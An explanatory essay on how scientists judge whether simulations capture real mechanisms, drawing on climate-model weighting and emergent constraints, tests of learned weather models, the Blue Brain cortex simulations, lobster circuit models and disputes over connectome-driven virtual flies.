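Agreement among thirty models is weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent models would be, because modelling groups borrow from one another. In 1990, two scientists published a formula for how eddies mix the ocean. Modellers put it into one American ocean model in 1994 and into another centre's climate model a few years later. Song and colleagues note that many models use a rain formula with the same mathematical form as the one in CAM6. If that form is wrong, agreement between these models may only reflect the shared mistake.

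Some centres also submit several versions of one model. Suppose one centre submits four versions that each warm by 3 °C, and two other centres submit one model each that warms by 2 °C. The plain average is 2.67 °C, but giving each family of models equal weight lowers it to 2.33 °C. Researchers increasingly weight models by family, sometimes in combination with weights for performance. However, Gyuleva and colleagues found that their results changed little when they stopped weighting families equally. Weighting also cannot correct a fault that every family shares.

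### The models that ran hot

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used to treat each model as an equally good estimate, a practice scientists nicknamed "model democracy". This became hard to defend when the sixth generation of models, CMIP6, arrived. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest article by climate scientists, reports that 27% of the new models had a higher sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air) than any model in the previous generation. In 18% of the new models, this warming was more than 5 °C.

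Other evidence suggested less warming. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. A major review in 2020 combined temperature records, evidence from the distant past and studies of individual processes. It estimated a two-in-three chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 2.6 to 4.1 °C of warming. The IPCC later gave a similar range. For its main projections, it weighted the models by how well they matched past warming and combined them with a simpler model that used the narrower range. The results showed 15 to 29% less additional warming by 2100 than the plain average of the new models.

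The guest article recommended leaving the hot models out of estimates of the most likely warming but still using them to study unlikely, very damaging outcomes. It also suggested examining each model's results at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when the model reaches it. A hot model gets there too early, but its picture of a world at 2 °C may be as good as any other model's. On some questions, such as future drought in the American Southwest, a model's sensitivity also has little to do with its results. These recommendations apply Parker's adequacy-for-purpose, since a model can be unsuitable for predicting when a change will happen but still useful for describing it.

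### Predicting the future from a relation across models

Much of the case against the hot models came from emergent constraints, which are relations across many models between something scientists can observe now and something they want to know about the future. The most common one links past warming to the transient climate response, which is how much a model warms in the roughly 70 years it takes carbon dioxide to double at 1% a year. Models that warmed faster in the past generally have a higher response.

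Suppose that across the models, the transient response is about eight times the past warming per decade. If measurements show that the Earth warmed by 0.20 °C per decade, we would estimate its transient response at 1.6 °C. We also need a physical explanation for the relation, because with many models and many things to measure, some strong correlations will appear by chance. The reasoning also fails if all the models make the same error in simulating the quantity we observe.

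Natural fluctuations can also distort the estimate, because both they and greenhouse gases affect real-world warming. Gyuleva and colleagues estimated that these fluctuations reduced warming by 0.026 °C per decade between 1981 and 2014, the period used in an influential earlier study. Correcting for this raised the estimated transient response by 0.21 °C. When they also included data up to 2024, they put the total error in the earlier estimates at about 0.3 °C.

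Climate scientists have also tested models against changes in the Earth's energy balance. Since 2001, satellites have measured how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it gives off, and the gap between the two has been growing. The models largely agree on how fast the gap should grow, perhaps because modellers tune them to the overall energy balance. But they disagree widely on how much of the change comes from sunlight and how much from outgoing heat. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the observed trends, particularly the separate trends in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat.

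The two constraints conflicted at first. Surface temperatures since 1981 gave Gyuleva and colleagues a transient response of 1.2 to 2.2 °C, while the satellite data gave 1.8 to 3.0 °C, and no model matched both observations. When they used the years 2001 to 2024 for both, the conflict shrank but did not disappear. Their revised range, 1.9 to 2.6 °C, is where the two estimates overlap. It may be too narrow, because the overlap is reliable only if both estimates are sound, and the remaining conflict suggests the models may still share a bias.

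*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) collected reactions to the study, published in *Earth's Future*. Trude Storelvmo of the University of Oslo thought the approach sound, while Drew Shindell of Duke University was not yet convinced that satellite trends are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva herself said the results need more evidence from other sources. If the results hold up, the scientists who screened out hot models were too strict. The guest article had suggested dropping models with a transient response above 2.2 °C, a value now well inside the revised range.

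Scientists can test an emergent constraint again on each new generation of models, because a relation that appeared by chance in one generation should weaken in the next. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), modellers began the first runs with the new scenarios in spring 2026.

### Do learned weather models respond like the atmosphere?

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based weather forecasts on standard scores. These networks learned from decades of past weather without being given the equations of motion, so a good forecast could come from something like physics or from patterns that only correlate with it.

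Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested one such network, Pangu-Weather, by disturbing it. They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. The network would normally start changing this average state straight away, so at every step they subtracted the change it would have made without a disturbance:

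next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + added disturbance

N stands for one step of the network. Without a disturbance, the simulated atmosphere stays still, so any change must come from the disturbance the researchers added. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented that.

Instead, the effects spread outwards at realistic speeds. In one experiment, the researchers lowered the pressure over one area, about five kilometres up, and left the air still. After an hour in the network's forecast, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. By three hours the wind had doubled and was turning clockwise, and by six it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure, as it does in the northern hemisphere because of the Earth's rotation. In another experiment, weak low-pressure areas over the tropical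 Atlantic did not develop, while those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a strong low died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from the condensation of water vapour, a process the network has no explicit formula for.

These results are better evidence about mechanism than a forecast score is. A network that had only memorised typical sequences of weather maps would probably have failed at least one of the tests, and the researchers had expected it to. But their conclusion that the network "encodes realistic physics" goes slightly beyond what the experiments show, because they judged the results by eye against textbook behaviour and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model. A network could also respond correctly in these four cases by using learned local rules that fail in other cases.

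Record-breaking weather is one place to look for such a breakdown. Zhang and co-workers (2026) found that three learned models, including Pangu-Weather, underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and that the errors grew with the size of the record. They concluded that learned models can't extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Each model gave a single forecast, which training had pushed towards the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 or 42, the average is 39, so the model forecasts no record even though the chance of one is 50%. Looking only at days when records were broken makes the underestimation look worse, because even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on those days.

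Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four newer learned models that produce many possible forecasts, and compared them with the leading European physics-based system. They scored every case in 2022, including false alarms. The learned models did better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage on heat grew for larger records, partly because the physics-based system forecast too many large records. Their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds that such models miss far fewer heat records than the European system.

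So the earlier failure was largely a product of how people had trained and scored the models, but the newer results do not show that learned models have the right physics. A ten-day forecast starts from the actual weather, which already contains much of what makes a heatwave, and the second study leaves open whether the models have trouble beyond their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the older kind of model and found that changing only the dataset they treated as the truth could reverse the ranking.

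### What carries over to other AI models

Several of these habits don't depend on physics, so researchers can also use them to study language models. They can check which results developers trained a model to produce, and give more weight to the others. They can test the parts of an explanation separately, in case errors in two parts cancel out. Many language models share a design and much of their training text, so finding the same feature in five of them may not count as five independent findings. Researchers can account for this by counting related models as one family. They can also run perfect-model tests, building a network with a known mechanism and checking whether their tools find it, though tools that pass may still fail on ordinarily trained networks.

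Other practices depend heavily on theory. Hakim and Masanam knew which way the wind should turn before they ran the experiment. When a researcher strengthens a feature labelled "deception" in a language model, no established theory predicts the result, so the prediction has to come from the explanation being tested. Emergent constraints are riskier still. Suppose someone finds that an internal measurement correlates with honest answers across twenty language models. This resembles the relation between past and future warming, but climate scientists can explain from the energy balance why their relation should hold. Without such an explanation, the pattern might not hold in a twenty-first language model.

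## What did simulations that fire like brain tissue show about the brain?

Climate modellers can start from equations that describe moving air and water anywhere on Earth. Neuroscientists have good equations for the electrical behaviour of a single nerve cell, but no accepted theory of what a whole piece of brain should do. Some hoped to get round this by simulating brain tissue cell by cell and letting the larger behaviour emerge. The best-known attempt was the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 under the neurobiologist Henry Markram at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Its goal, according to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, was a simulation of the brain detailed enough to include the shapes of neurons and the proteins that carry their electrical currents.

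Researchers soon argued over how much of this detail a simulation needs. In November 2009, an IBM team under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation with roughly as many neurons and connections as a cat's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Markram wrote to IBM and called the announcement a hoax, because Modha's neurons were simple points without the branches and ion channels of real ones. Markram was right that matching a cat's brain in size doesn't make a simulation work like one, but adding detail doesn't guarantee that either. Researchers still have to show that the detail changes what the simulation does.

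### Building a piece of cortex from measurements

A neuron fires when it produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that serves as a signal. Each spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition).

Bottom-up modellers measure a sample of neurons and synapses, sort them into types, and use statistical rules to assemble a simulated block of tissue from them. Then they run the simulation to see whether realistic activity emerges. The method depends on neurons falling into types. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* points out that if neurons varied without limit, we could learn nothing about one by measuring another.

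Blue Brain published its first major result ten years after the project began. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a simulated block of cortex from the area of a two-week-old rat's brain that handles touch in the hind limb. The block was 0.29 cubic millimetres and contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

The team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. It could classify 2,052 of them by shape and traced 1,009 in three dimensions. It also tested how more than 3,900 neurons responded to injected current. Combining shape with firing behaviour gave 207 types of neuron.

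The team inferred most of the wiring, whereas fly and worm researchers can start from measured maps. The team placed traced neurons and slightly altered copies of them in a virtual block, and a program found about 640 million places where an axon passed close to another neuron. The program then kept about 37 million of these, following rules based on the density of synapses in real tissue and the usual number of synapses between two connected neurons.

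The team also had to infer the strength of most synapses. At first the simulated neurons responded too weakly to one another. The team concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the strengths, and multiplied them by about three for excitatory synapses and two for inhibitory ones so that the responses matched those of real neurons. It then applied average values to the many kinds of connection that nobody had measured. The team tested the model on ten kinds of connection that it had not used for the adjustment, and the simulated and real responses had a correlation of 0.6. The test was fair but small, because the model contains 1,941 kinds of connection.

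Assembling the data was useful in itself. Published counts of neurons in rat cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses, so the team recounted and found about 109,000.

### What the simulated tissue did

Experimenters usually keep brain slices in a fluid with about twice as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain. At that level, the simulated tissue produced slow bursts of firing, about one a second, as real slices do. When Markram and colleagues lowered the simulated calcium, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly, no longer acting together. The team then lowered the calcium around real slices, and the bursts stopped there too. This is stronger evidence than a match with old data, because the team ran the simulation before the experiment.

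The team also tried to reproduce published experiments on living animals without changing the model's original parameters, a policy it called "zero tweak". To imitate the flick of a whisker, it sent one pulse through 60 of the fibres that bring signals into the cortex. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons generally fired first, as in rats, though fewer neurons reduced their firing than in rats. The simulation also had both choristers, neurons that fire along with the rest of the population, and soloists, which fire in their own pattern, but it had somewhat too many choristers. It did not reproduce the alternation between active and quiet states that living cortex can show.

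These animals were often adults, and some experiments involved other parts of the cortex or other species. Markram and his co-authors were surprised that a model of immature rat tissue could match the results, and suggested that the patterns come from fundamental properties of cortical circuits. But we would also expect such matches if many quite different networks produce the same patterns.

### How severe was the test?

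The project defended itself against the charge of tuning by saying that it had fitted the parts separately. It adjusted simulated neurons to match recordings of neurons, and synapses to match recordings of synapses, but didn't then change either to improve the behaviour of the network. The network could therefore have behaved unrealistically. This is a good defence, and many climate modellers could not use it to defend their models' match with past warming.

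Even so, the team had to choose a calcium level and decide how much current to inject into each neuron to bring it close to firing. It ran all its comparisons with living animals near the point where the network switches between bursts and irregular firing, and reported that the patterns appeared only near that point. In several comparisons, it set calcium to 1.25 to 1.27 millimolar, although the measurements it cites for living brains are mostly between 0.9 and 1.1. The team chose two settings rather than tuning thousands of parameters, but that choice determined whether the patterns appeared.

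The patterns also may not have depended on the detailed biology. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, a critical history of the project, notes that Blue Brain found the combination of travelling waves and sparse firing encouraging because both occur in living brains. But earlier large-scale models had produced similar activity regardless of how much biological detail they included. Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, adds that most theoretical neuroscientists could predict such waves, including their speed and shape, from the network's architecture using pencil and paper.

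The simpler models serve as null models because they produce the waves without the detailed cells. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the detailed cells are right is therefore close to 1, so the waves are little evidence for it. This argument does not rule out every match between simulation and brain as evidence. Frégnac does not show that a crude network would also reproduce the order in which different cell types respond to a whisker.

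Frégnac also points out that some settings that control how excitable the network is came from much simpler empirical models, including models of how synapses release their chemical signals. For the calcium experiment, for example, the team gave the simulation curves from earlier experiments that describe how strongly each kind of synapse depends on calcium. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar then shifted the balance between excitation and inhibition about 3.5 times in favour of inhibition, which the team thinks probably explains the switch. A network of much simpler neurons with the same curves might switch in the same way, in which case the successful prediction would support the curves more than the detailed cell models.

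### The imitation game

Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed a way to decide how much detail a simulation needs. They adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In their version, an observer sees how real tissue and a simulation respond to the same input and has to say which is which. Bownds (2015), in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?*, quotes their article at length.

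Koch and Buice asked why Blue Brain had stopped at its level of detail. Blue Brain's equations describe the total current through thousands of ion channels. The team could have simulated the random opening and closing of each channel, or simplified the model by removing the electrical activity in the neurons' branches. Koch and Buice found no rigorous argument for the level the team chose. They recommended adding a mechanism only if a trained observer can detect its effect on a specific set of measurements.

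If an observer can't tell a very detailed simulation's firing from that of real tissue, whatever the simulation leaves out is apparently irrelevant to firing. If the same is true of a simpler simulation, the extra detail in the first is apparently irrelevant too. Modellers learn more by removing parts until the observer notices a difference than by adding parts to a simulation that already fires like tissue.

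The result depends on what the observer can measure. Frégnac gives the example of a neuron that stays silent because inhibition cancels the excitation it receives. Its spike record looks the same as that of a neuron at rest, though the currents inside the two cells are quite different. A detail that is irrelevant to normal firing can also be essential for another purpose. For example, predicting the effect of a drug that blocks one type of ion channel requires a model that contains that channel.

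### Different circuits with the same rhythm

A simulation could fire like brain tissue even with the wrong settings. The clearest demonstration comes from a much smaller system, the cluster of neurons that drives a lobster's stomach muscles. Three groups of these neurons fire in turn, over and over, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a simplified model with one neuron for each group, joined by seven synapses.

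They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and they simulated every one. They also had recordings of the rhythm from 99 lobsters, from which they calculated the normal range of 15 features, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 of its features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

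About four million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order, and 452,516, or 2.2%, passed on all 15 features. The circuits that passed had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and the strengths of six of the seven synapses ranged from zero to the highest value in the study. Two of these circuits had very similar rhythms, but every setting that Prinz and colleagues compared differed between them by at least a factor of three.

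The researchers also ran a stricter test. They picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looked for circuits within 10% of it on all 15 features. They found 633, and the strengths of most synapses in these circuits still covered their full range.

The rhythm did restrict one setting, the strength of the synapse from the second neuron to the third. It was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed, although the study allowed values up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. Output can therefore restrict some parts of a mechanism while leaving others almost completely open, and a modeller who has found only one successful circuit can't tell which parts are restricted.

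*Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examines whether real nervous systems vary as much as these models do. Even if they don't, such different models can still match the same activity, so a match alone doesn't identify the mechanism. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result with another model of the same rhythm. In a set of circuits with similar timing, 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

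Jirsa thinks bottom-up modellers can tolerate this non-identifiability. Brains differ from one another and still work, so he argues that a realistic model should also work with many combinations of settings. This flexibility may even help explain how brains withstand injury. His defence seems sound, but it means one successful simulation shows only that its settings are sufficient to produce the activity.

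Modellers can follow Beven's approach in hydrology, keeping many successful versions of a model and looking for conclusions that hold across them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* did this with the lobster rhythm, using 100 models with different settings and similar output to make sure that its results did not depend on one set of settings. Disturbing circuits with similar output can also help to tell them apart. For example, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes injecting current into a rhythmic network. The resulting shift in timing can reveal how strongly individual neurons are connected.

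### Why validated cells don't make a validated network

Blue Brain relied heavily on checking the parts of its simulation, on the reasoning that a network of realistic cells should behave realistically. Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, argue that this doesn't follow, because neurons interact nonlinearly and small changes in a cell can have large effects on a circuit.

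In an invented example, a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, which leaves 5 units of net excitation to make it fire. A model with excitation 5% too strong would pass most tests of a single synapse. But the neuron in the model has 105 − 95 = 10 units of net excitation, twice the correct amount, and it sends its extra spikes to thousands of other neurons.

In *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) rebuilt a published network of 1,000 simple neurons on SpiNNaker, a computer that is designed to imitate networks of neurons and represents numbers with limited precision. Both versions were supposed to carry out the same equations, so differences between them were a problem of verification. They found that even small errors in the behaviour of single neurons showed up in the activity of the whole network.

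Gutzen and colleagues therefore recommend testing networks directly as well. They compare statistics because nobody can expect a simulation to reproduce every spike. Some statistics describe single neurons, such as how often each one fires and how regular the gaps between its spikes are. Others describe how the activity of different neurons is related. Two neurons that each fire five times a second might fire in unison or independently, and only a measure of correlation would distinguish these cases. They calculate correlations over both 2 and 100 milliseconds, because neurons can speed up and slow down together without firing at exactly the same moments. They also look for groups of neurons that are active together and for spike sequences that repeat more often than they would by chance.

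To measure how far a simulation is from real tissue on one of these statistics, they use the effect size

d = (average in simulation − average in tissue) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation combines the spread in both sets of data. If simulated neurons fire 6 times a second on average, real ones fire 5 times, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. But an effect size of zero doesn't guarantee a match. If half the simulated neurons are silent and half fire 10 times a second, the average is still 5. The researchers therefore compare the whole distributions too, and test each statistic separately, since a network can match on a complicated one and fail on a simple one.

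These tests catch errors that single-cell tests miss, and they replace judgements by eye with numbers that other teams can check. But they still compare only activity, so two circuits as different as those in the lobster study could both pass.

### A simpler model with a narrower question

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann, then at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, built a model with much simpler neurons than Blue Brain's. It covers the cortex under one square millimetre of surface and has about 80,000 neurons, more than twice as many as Blue Brain's block of rat cortex. Each neuron adds up its input and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons have the same internal properties, so the model's layers differ mainly in their wiring and in how much input they get from outside.

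They wanted to know whether these differences could explain why neurons in some layers of the cortex fire more than neurons in others. Gutzen and colleagues report that the model reproduces the characteristic firing patterns of the layers. Potjans and Diesmann left out differences between the neurons' internal properties, so those differences aren't necessary to produce these patterns, though they might still contribute in real cortex.

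A match with a detailed model is harder to interpret than a match with a simple one, because any of the detailed model's many parts might be responsible. But Blue Brain's researchers switched off whole layers or types of neuron, which showed how each affected the balance between bursts and irregular firing. Another advantage of the simple model is that theorists can analyse approximations of such networks mathematically and see why they behave as they do. The simple model can't answer questions about branches or ion channels, which it wasn't built to address.

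### What the newest simulations are for

Computers can now run much larger networks. In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They presented it as a technical milestone and hope later versions will help study diseases such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's. Diesmann's group at Jülich plans to use Europe's JUPITER supercomputer to simulate about 20 billion simple neurons, roughly as many as in the human cortex. The group wants to test whether ideas developed on small networks still hold at full size. Unlike the Jülich network, a disease model would have to respond correctly to damage.

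Blue Brain ended in December 2024 without having simulated a whole human brain. Its researchers have continued to publish. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times larger than the one from 2015. The researchers offer it as a general tool for investigating how the parts of the cortex shape its activity, and have released the software so that others can correct and extend it.

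When Isbister and colleagues first ran the new model, its neurons did not fire because they lacked the input that real neurons receive from the rest of the brain, through about twice as many synapses as the model contains. The researchers replaced this input with a fluctuating signal and tuned its ten adjustable numbers until each group of neurons fired at a chosen fraction of the rate measured in living animals. The realistic average firing rates are therefore a result of tuning, and other results are better evidence. The groups that needed the most extra input were generally those with the most missing synapses, and the model also matched the timing of responses to a touched whisker to within milliseconds. The researchers recreated five published experiments and used two for calibration, which left three as more independent tests.

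They also built a version with different wiring, based on electron microscope images that show which neurons the inhibitory cells tend to connect to, and where on those neurons. In this version, the inhibitory neurons received more inhibition and needed more outside input to reach the observed firing rates. Because the researchers could offset the new wiring by adjusting the input, they could not tell from the firing rates which wiring was closer to the real one. But with the new wiring, excitatory neurons in the upper layers responded more strongly to a stimulus, and those in the deeper layers more weakly, so recordings of those responses could help to decide between the two versions.

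## Can the wrong nervous system produce the right behaviour?

When Blue Brain's researchers changed the wiring of their newest model, they could restore its normal firing rates by adjusting its input. People who connect a simulated brain to a simulated body often put a trained neural network between the two. That network has far more adjustable parameters and can make up for far bigger mistakes. In 2026, a team at the University of Washington got a simulated fruit fly to walk with a worm's nervous system.

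### The fly that Eon Systems called an upload

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains on computers, used this map for a video it released in early March 2026. In the video, a virtual fly walks around a sandpit, cleans its antennae, finds some banana and starts to eat, while a brain flickers beside it. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted, attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He thought the result showed how much information lies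 in a brain's wiring, as opposed to the details of its neurons.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more careful account. Eon had combined parts published by other groups. Its brain model used simple threshold neurons, like those in the Jülich model of the cortex. When the virtual fly touched sugar, the program activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and when virtual dust settled on the antennae, it activated the neurons that sense touch there. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read a few output neurons and turned their activity into commands for the body. One type of neuron set the forward speed, two others controlled steering, and others started grooming or feeding. Eon chose by hand how strongly each affected the body.

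The body model, NeuroMechFly, did the walking. It is a simulated fly with 87 joints, and its controllers had learned to imitate the steps of real flies. The brain model in effect supplied commands such as "forward" or "turn left", and the controllers worked out how to move the six legs. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and Eon's model contained none of them. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let us predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but we can't judge the brain model by how smoothly the simulated fly walks.

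The brain activity on screen had even less to do with the walking. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the glowing neurons came from a second model, which covers only the fly's visual system. Eon fed that model's activity into the main brain model, but described it as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. Viewers who saw lifelike activity beside lifelike behaviour could easily assume that the activity caused the behaviour.

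The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also objected that a body with built-in walking can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. A three-line script could probably have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had published too little for anyone to tell whether its model was better than a random one. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates noted that the simulated fly doesn't fly and that Eon still hadn't explained the 91% figure.

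Andregg stood by his claim, telling The Verge that uploading comes in degrees and that he and his collaborators think the fly is conscious in a limited sense. But Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its technical account, Eon also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. The demonstration is hardly evidence about wiring at all, because Eon did not report how the same body behaved with any other wiring.

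### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, who leads the Washington team, had reviewed several grant applications for projects like Eon's. Her team began building a counterexample in December 2025 and released it as *The digital sphinx* about two weeks after Eon's announcement. Its brain comes from *C. elegans*, a legless worm that crawls by bending its body.

The sphinx works in a loop. Sensors on the simulated fly body send signals to the worm network through wiring that the team deliberately made biologically meaningless. Activity then spreads through the worm's 302 neurons, whose connection strengths are fixed. An artificial neural network, called the decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. As the legs move, the sensors send new signals to the worm network.

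The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, a method that tries variations and favours those that score higher. Leg movements scored higher the closer they came to those of real walking flies. After training, the sphinx walked like a fly.

All the learning took place in the decoder. The worm network was the same before and after training, and it had never contained instructions for moving six jointed legs. A simplified case shows how little a decoder needs. Suppose the brain model supplies only two signals, which rise and fall in a steady rhythm a quarter of a cycle apart. We can write them as sin t and cos t, and let the decoder move each leg by a weighted sum of the two:

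leg position = a × sin t + b × cos t

With a = 1 and b = 0, a leg swings in time with the first signal. With a = −1, it swings in the opposite direction. Flies walk by moving three legs together while the other three do the opposite, so these two settings give a crude version of the gait. Other values of a and b produce a swing of any size, starting at any point in the cycle. The rhythm could come from a worm, a fly or a pair of metronomes, because the gait is stored entirely in the values of a and b.

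The real decoder is more flexible than this and receives more signals. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness for deep learning to map its activity to realistic leg movements. If a wrong brain can walk about as well as the right one after this kind of training, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the walking is almost no evidence that the brain model is right.

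### Could the model have given itself away?

The journal eLife published the preprint with three reviews, and the reviewers welcomed the warning but wanted better evidence for it. According to the preprint, a randomly connected network would work as well as the worm's, as in reservoir computing, where engineers leave a random network untouched and train only the part that reads its activity. The first reviewer pointed out that the team had not tested a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or a simpler source of signals. This reviewer also thought the warning should cover all trained models with many parameters, whatever the training method.

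The missing test matters because the worm's wiring might have helped produce the walking. Worms crawl in a regular wave, and biologists think that simple rhythm-generating circuits drive a fly's legs too. The second and third reviewers suggested that the decoder might have adapted a useful rhythm from the worm network to walking. The third suspected that a worm's brain would be harder to adapt to other behaviour, such as navigating by sight. If they are right, the sphinx is slightly less meaningless than its makers say, though it would still be a bad account of how a fly's brain controls walking.

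Brunton and her colleagues knew from the start that their model was wrong, because they had put a worm's brain in it. The third reviewer also asked a harder question: if they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors sensibly, could they have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful?

The model's behaviour could not have revealed that the wiring was wrong, because training had made it match the real animal's behaviour. Activity inside the brain model would be little help either. The brain model receives input from the leg sensors, so some of its neurons would probably fire in time with the steps whatever the wiring, and a recording could easily look like a brain controlling a walk.

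Another test is to damage the brain model and see whether the fly falls over. It probably would, since the decoder was trained on that particular network and has no other input. But the same would happen if the decoder had been trained on a random network and that network were damaged, so this test shows only that the decoder depends on the network. A better test is to replace the brain model, train a decoder from scratch and compare the results. If the fly walks just as well with the replacement, the original wiring doesn't explain the walking.

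The second reviewer wondered whether sparsity could indicate a meaningful model, since the sphinx's solution used many neurons. Sparsity seems to be an unreliable sign. Two rhythmic neurons from any animal would be enough in the simplified case above, while real fly brains often spread a command over many neurons.

Examining the trained model alone therefore does not seem to be enough to answer the third reviewer's question. Researchers need to compare the model with others trained in the same way, or get it to predict something that training did not determine.

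### Rewiring the fly's brain

Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) made the first kind of comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They used the fly connectome to control a different simulated fly body. They kept the connections fixed and trained the encoder that brought in sensory signals, the decoder that moved the body, and a set of numbers for each neuron that stood in for properties the connectome doesn't record.

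They then put three other networks through the same training. In the rewired connectome, each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had random partners. The random network kept only the total numbers of neurons and connections. The last was an ordinary artificial network with more adjustable numbers than the fly version. The researchers measured how far each simulated fly's body angle was from the target:

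| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

On a straight path, the rewired connectome was only about three degrees worse than the real one, a difference that few people would notice in a video. A successful walk is therefore weak evidence for the wiring, and the difference between the networks is much better evidence. The real connectome had the smallest error at every speed and turning rate tested, which suggests that a random network would not do equally well, at least in this set-up.

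The comparison was slightly uneven because connections in the real connectome varied in strength, while those in the rewired and random networks all had the same strength. However, Jin and colleagues report that the fly connectome still outperformed the others when they removed these differences. It is less clear which feature of the wiring helps, because random rewiring also destroys general features, such as symmetry between the two halves of the brain, and an invented network with those features might do just as well. All four networks also began by copying the movements of an existing artificial controller. The study shows that fly wiring is a good starting point for learning to walk, but the trained network may still use a different method from the fly's.

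The researchers also looked at activity inside the trained connectome model. They found that different classes of neurons had developed different patterns of activity, which they consider consistent with recordings from real flies. They saw no comparable pattern in the random network and concluded that the fly's wiring was responsible. But the random network was the weakest of the comparison networks. The rewired connectome controlled the body far better and would have been a stricter test.

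### Predictions tested in living flies

The main brain model in Eon's video has much better support than the video itself. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) ran the model without a body or a decoder and did not train it on any task. The connection strengths came from the connectome, and most other settings came from earlier research. The only free parameter was how strongly a single connection affects the next neuron.

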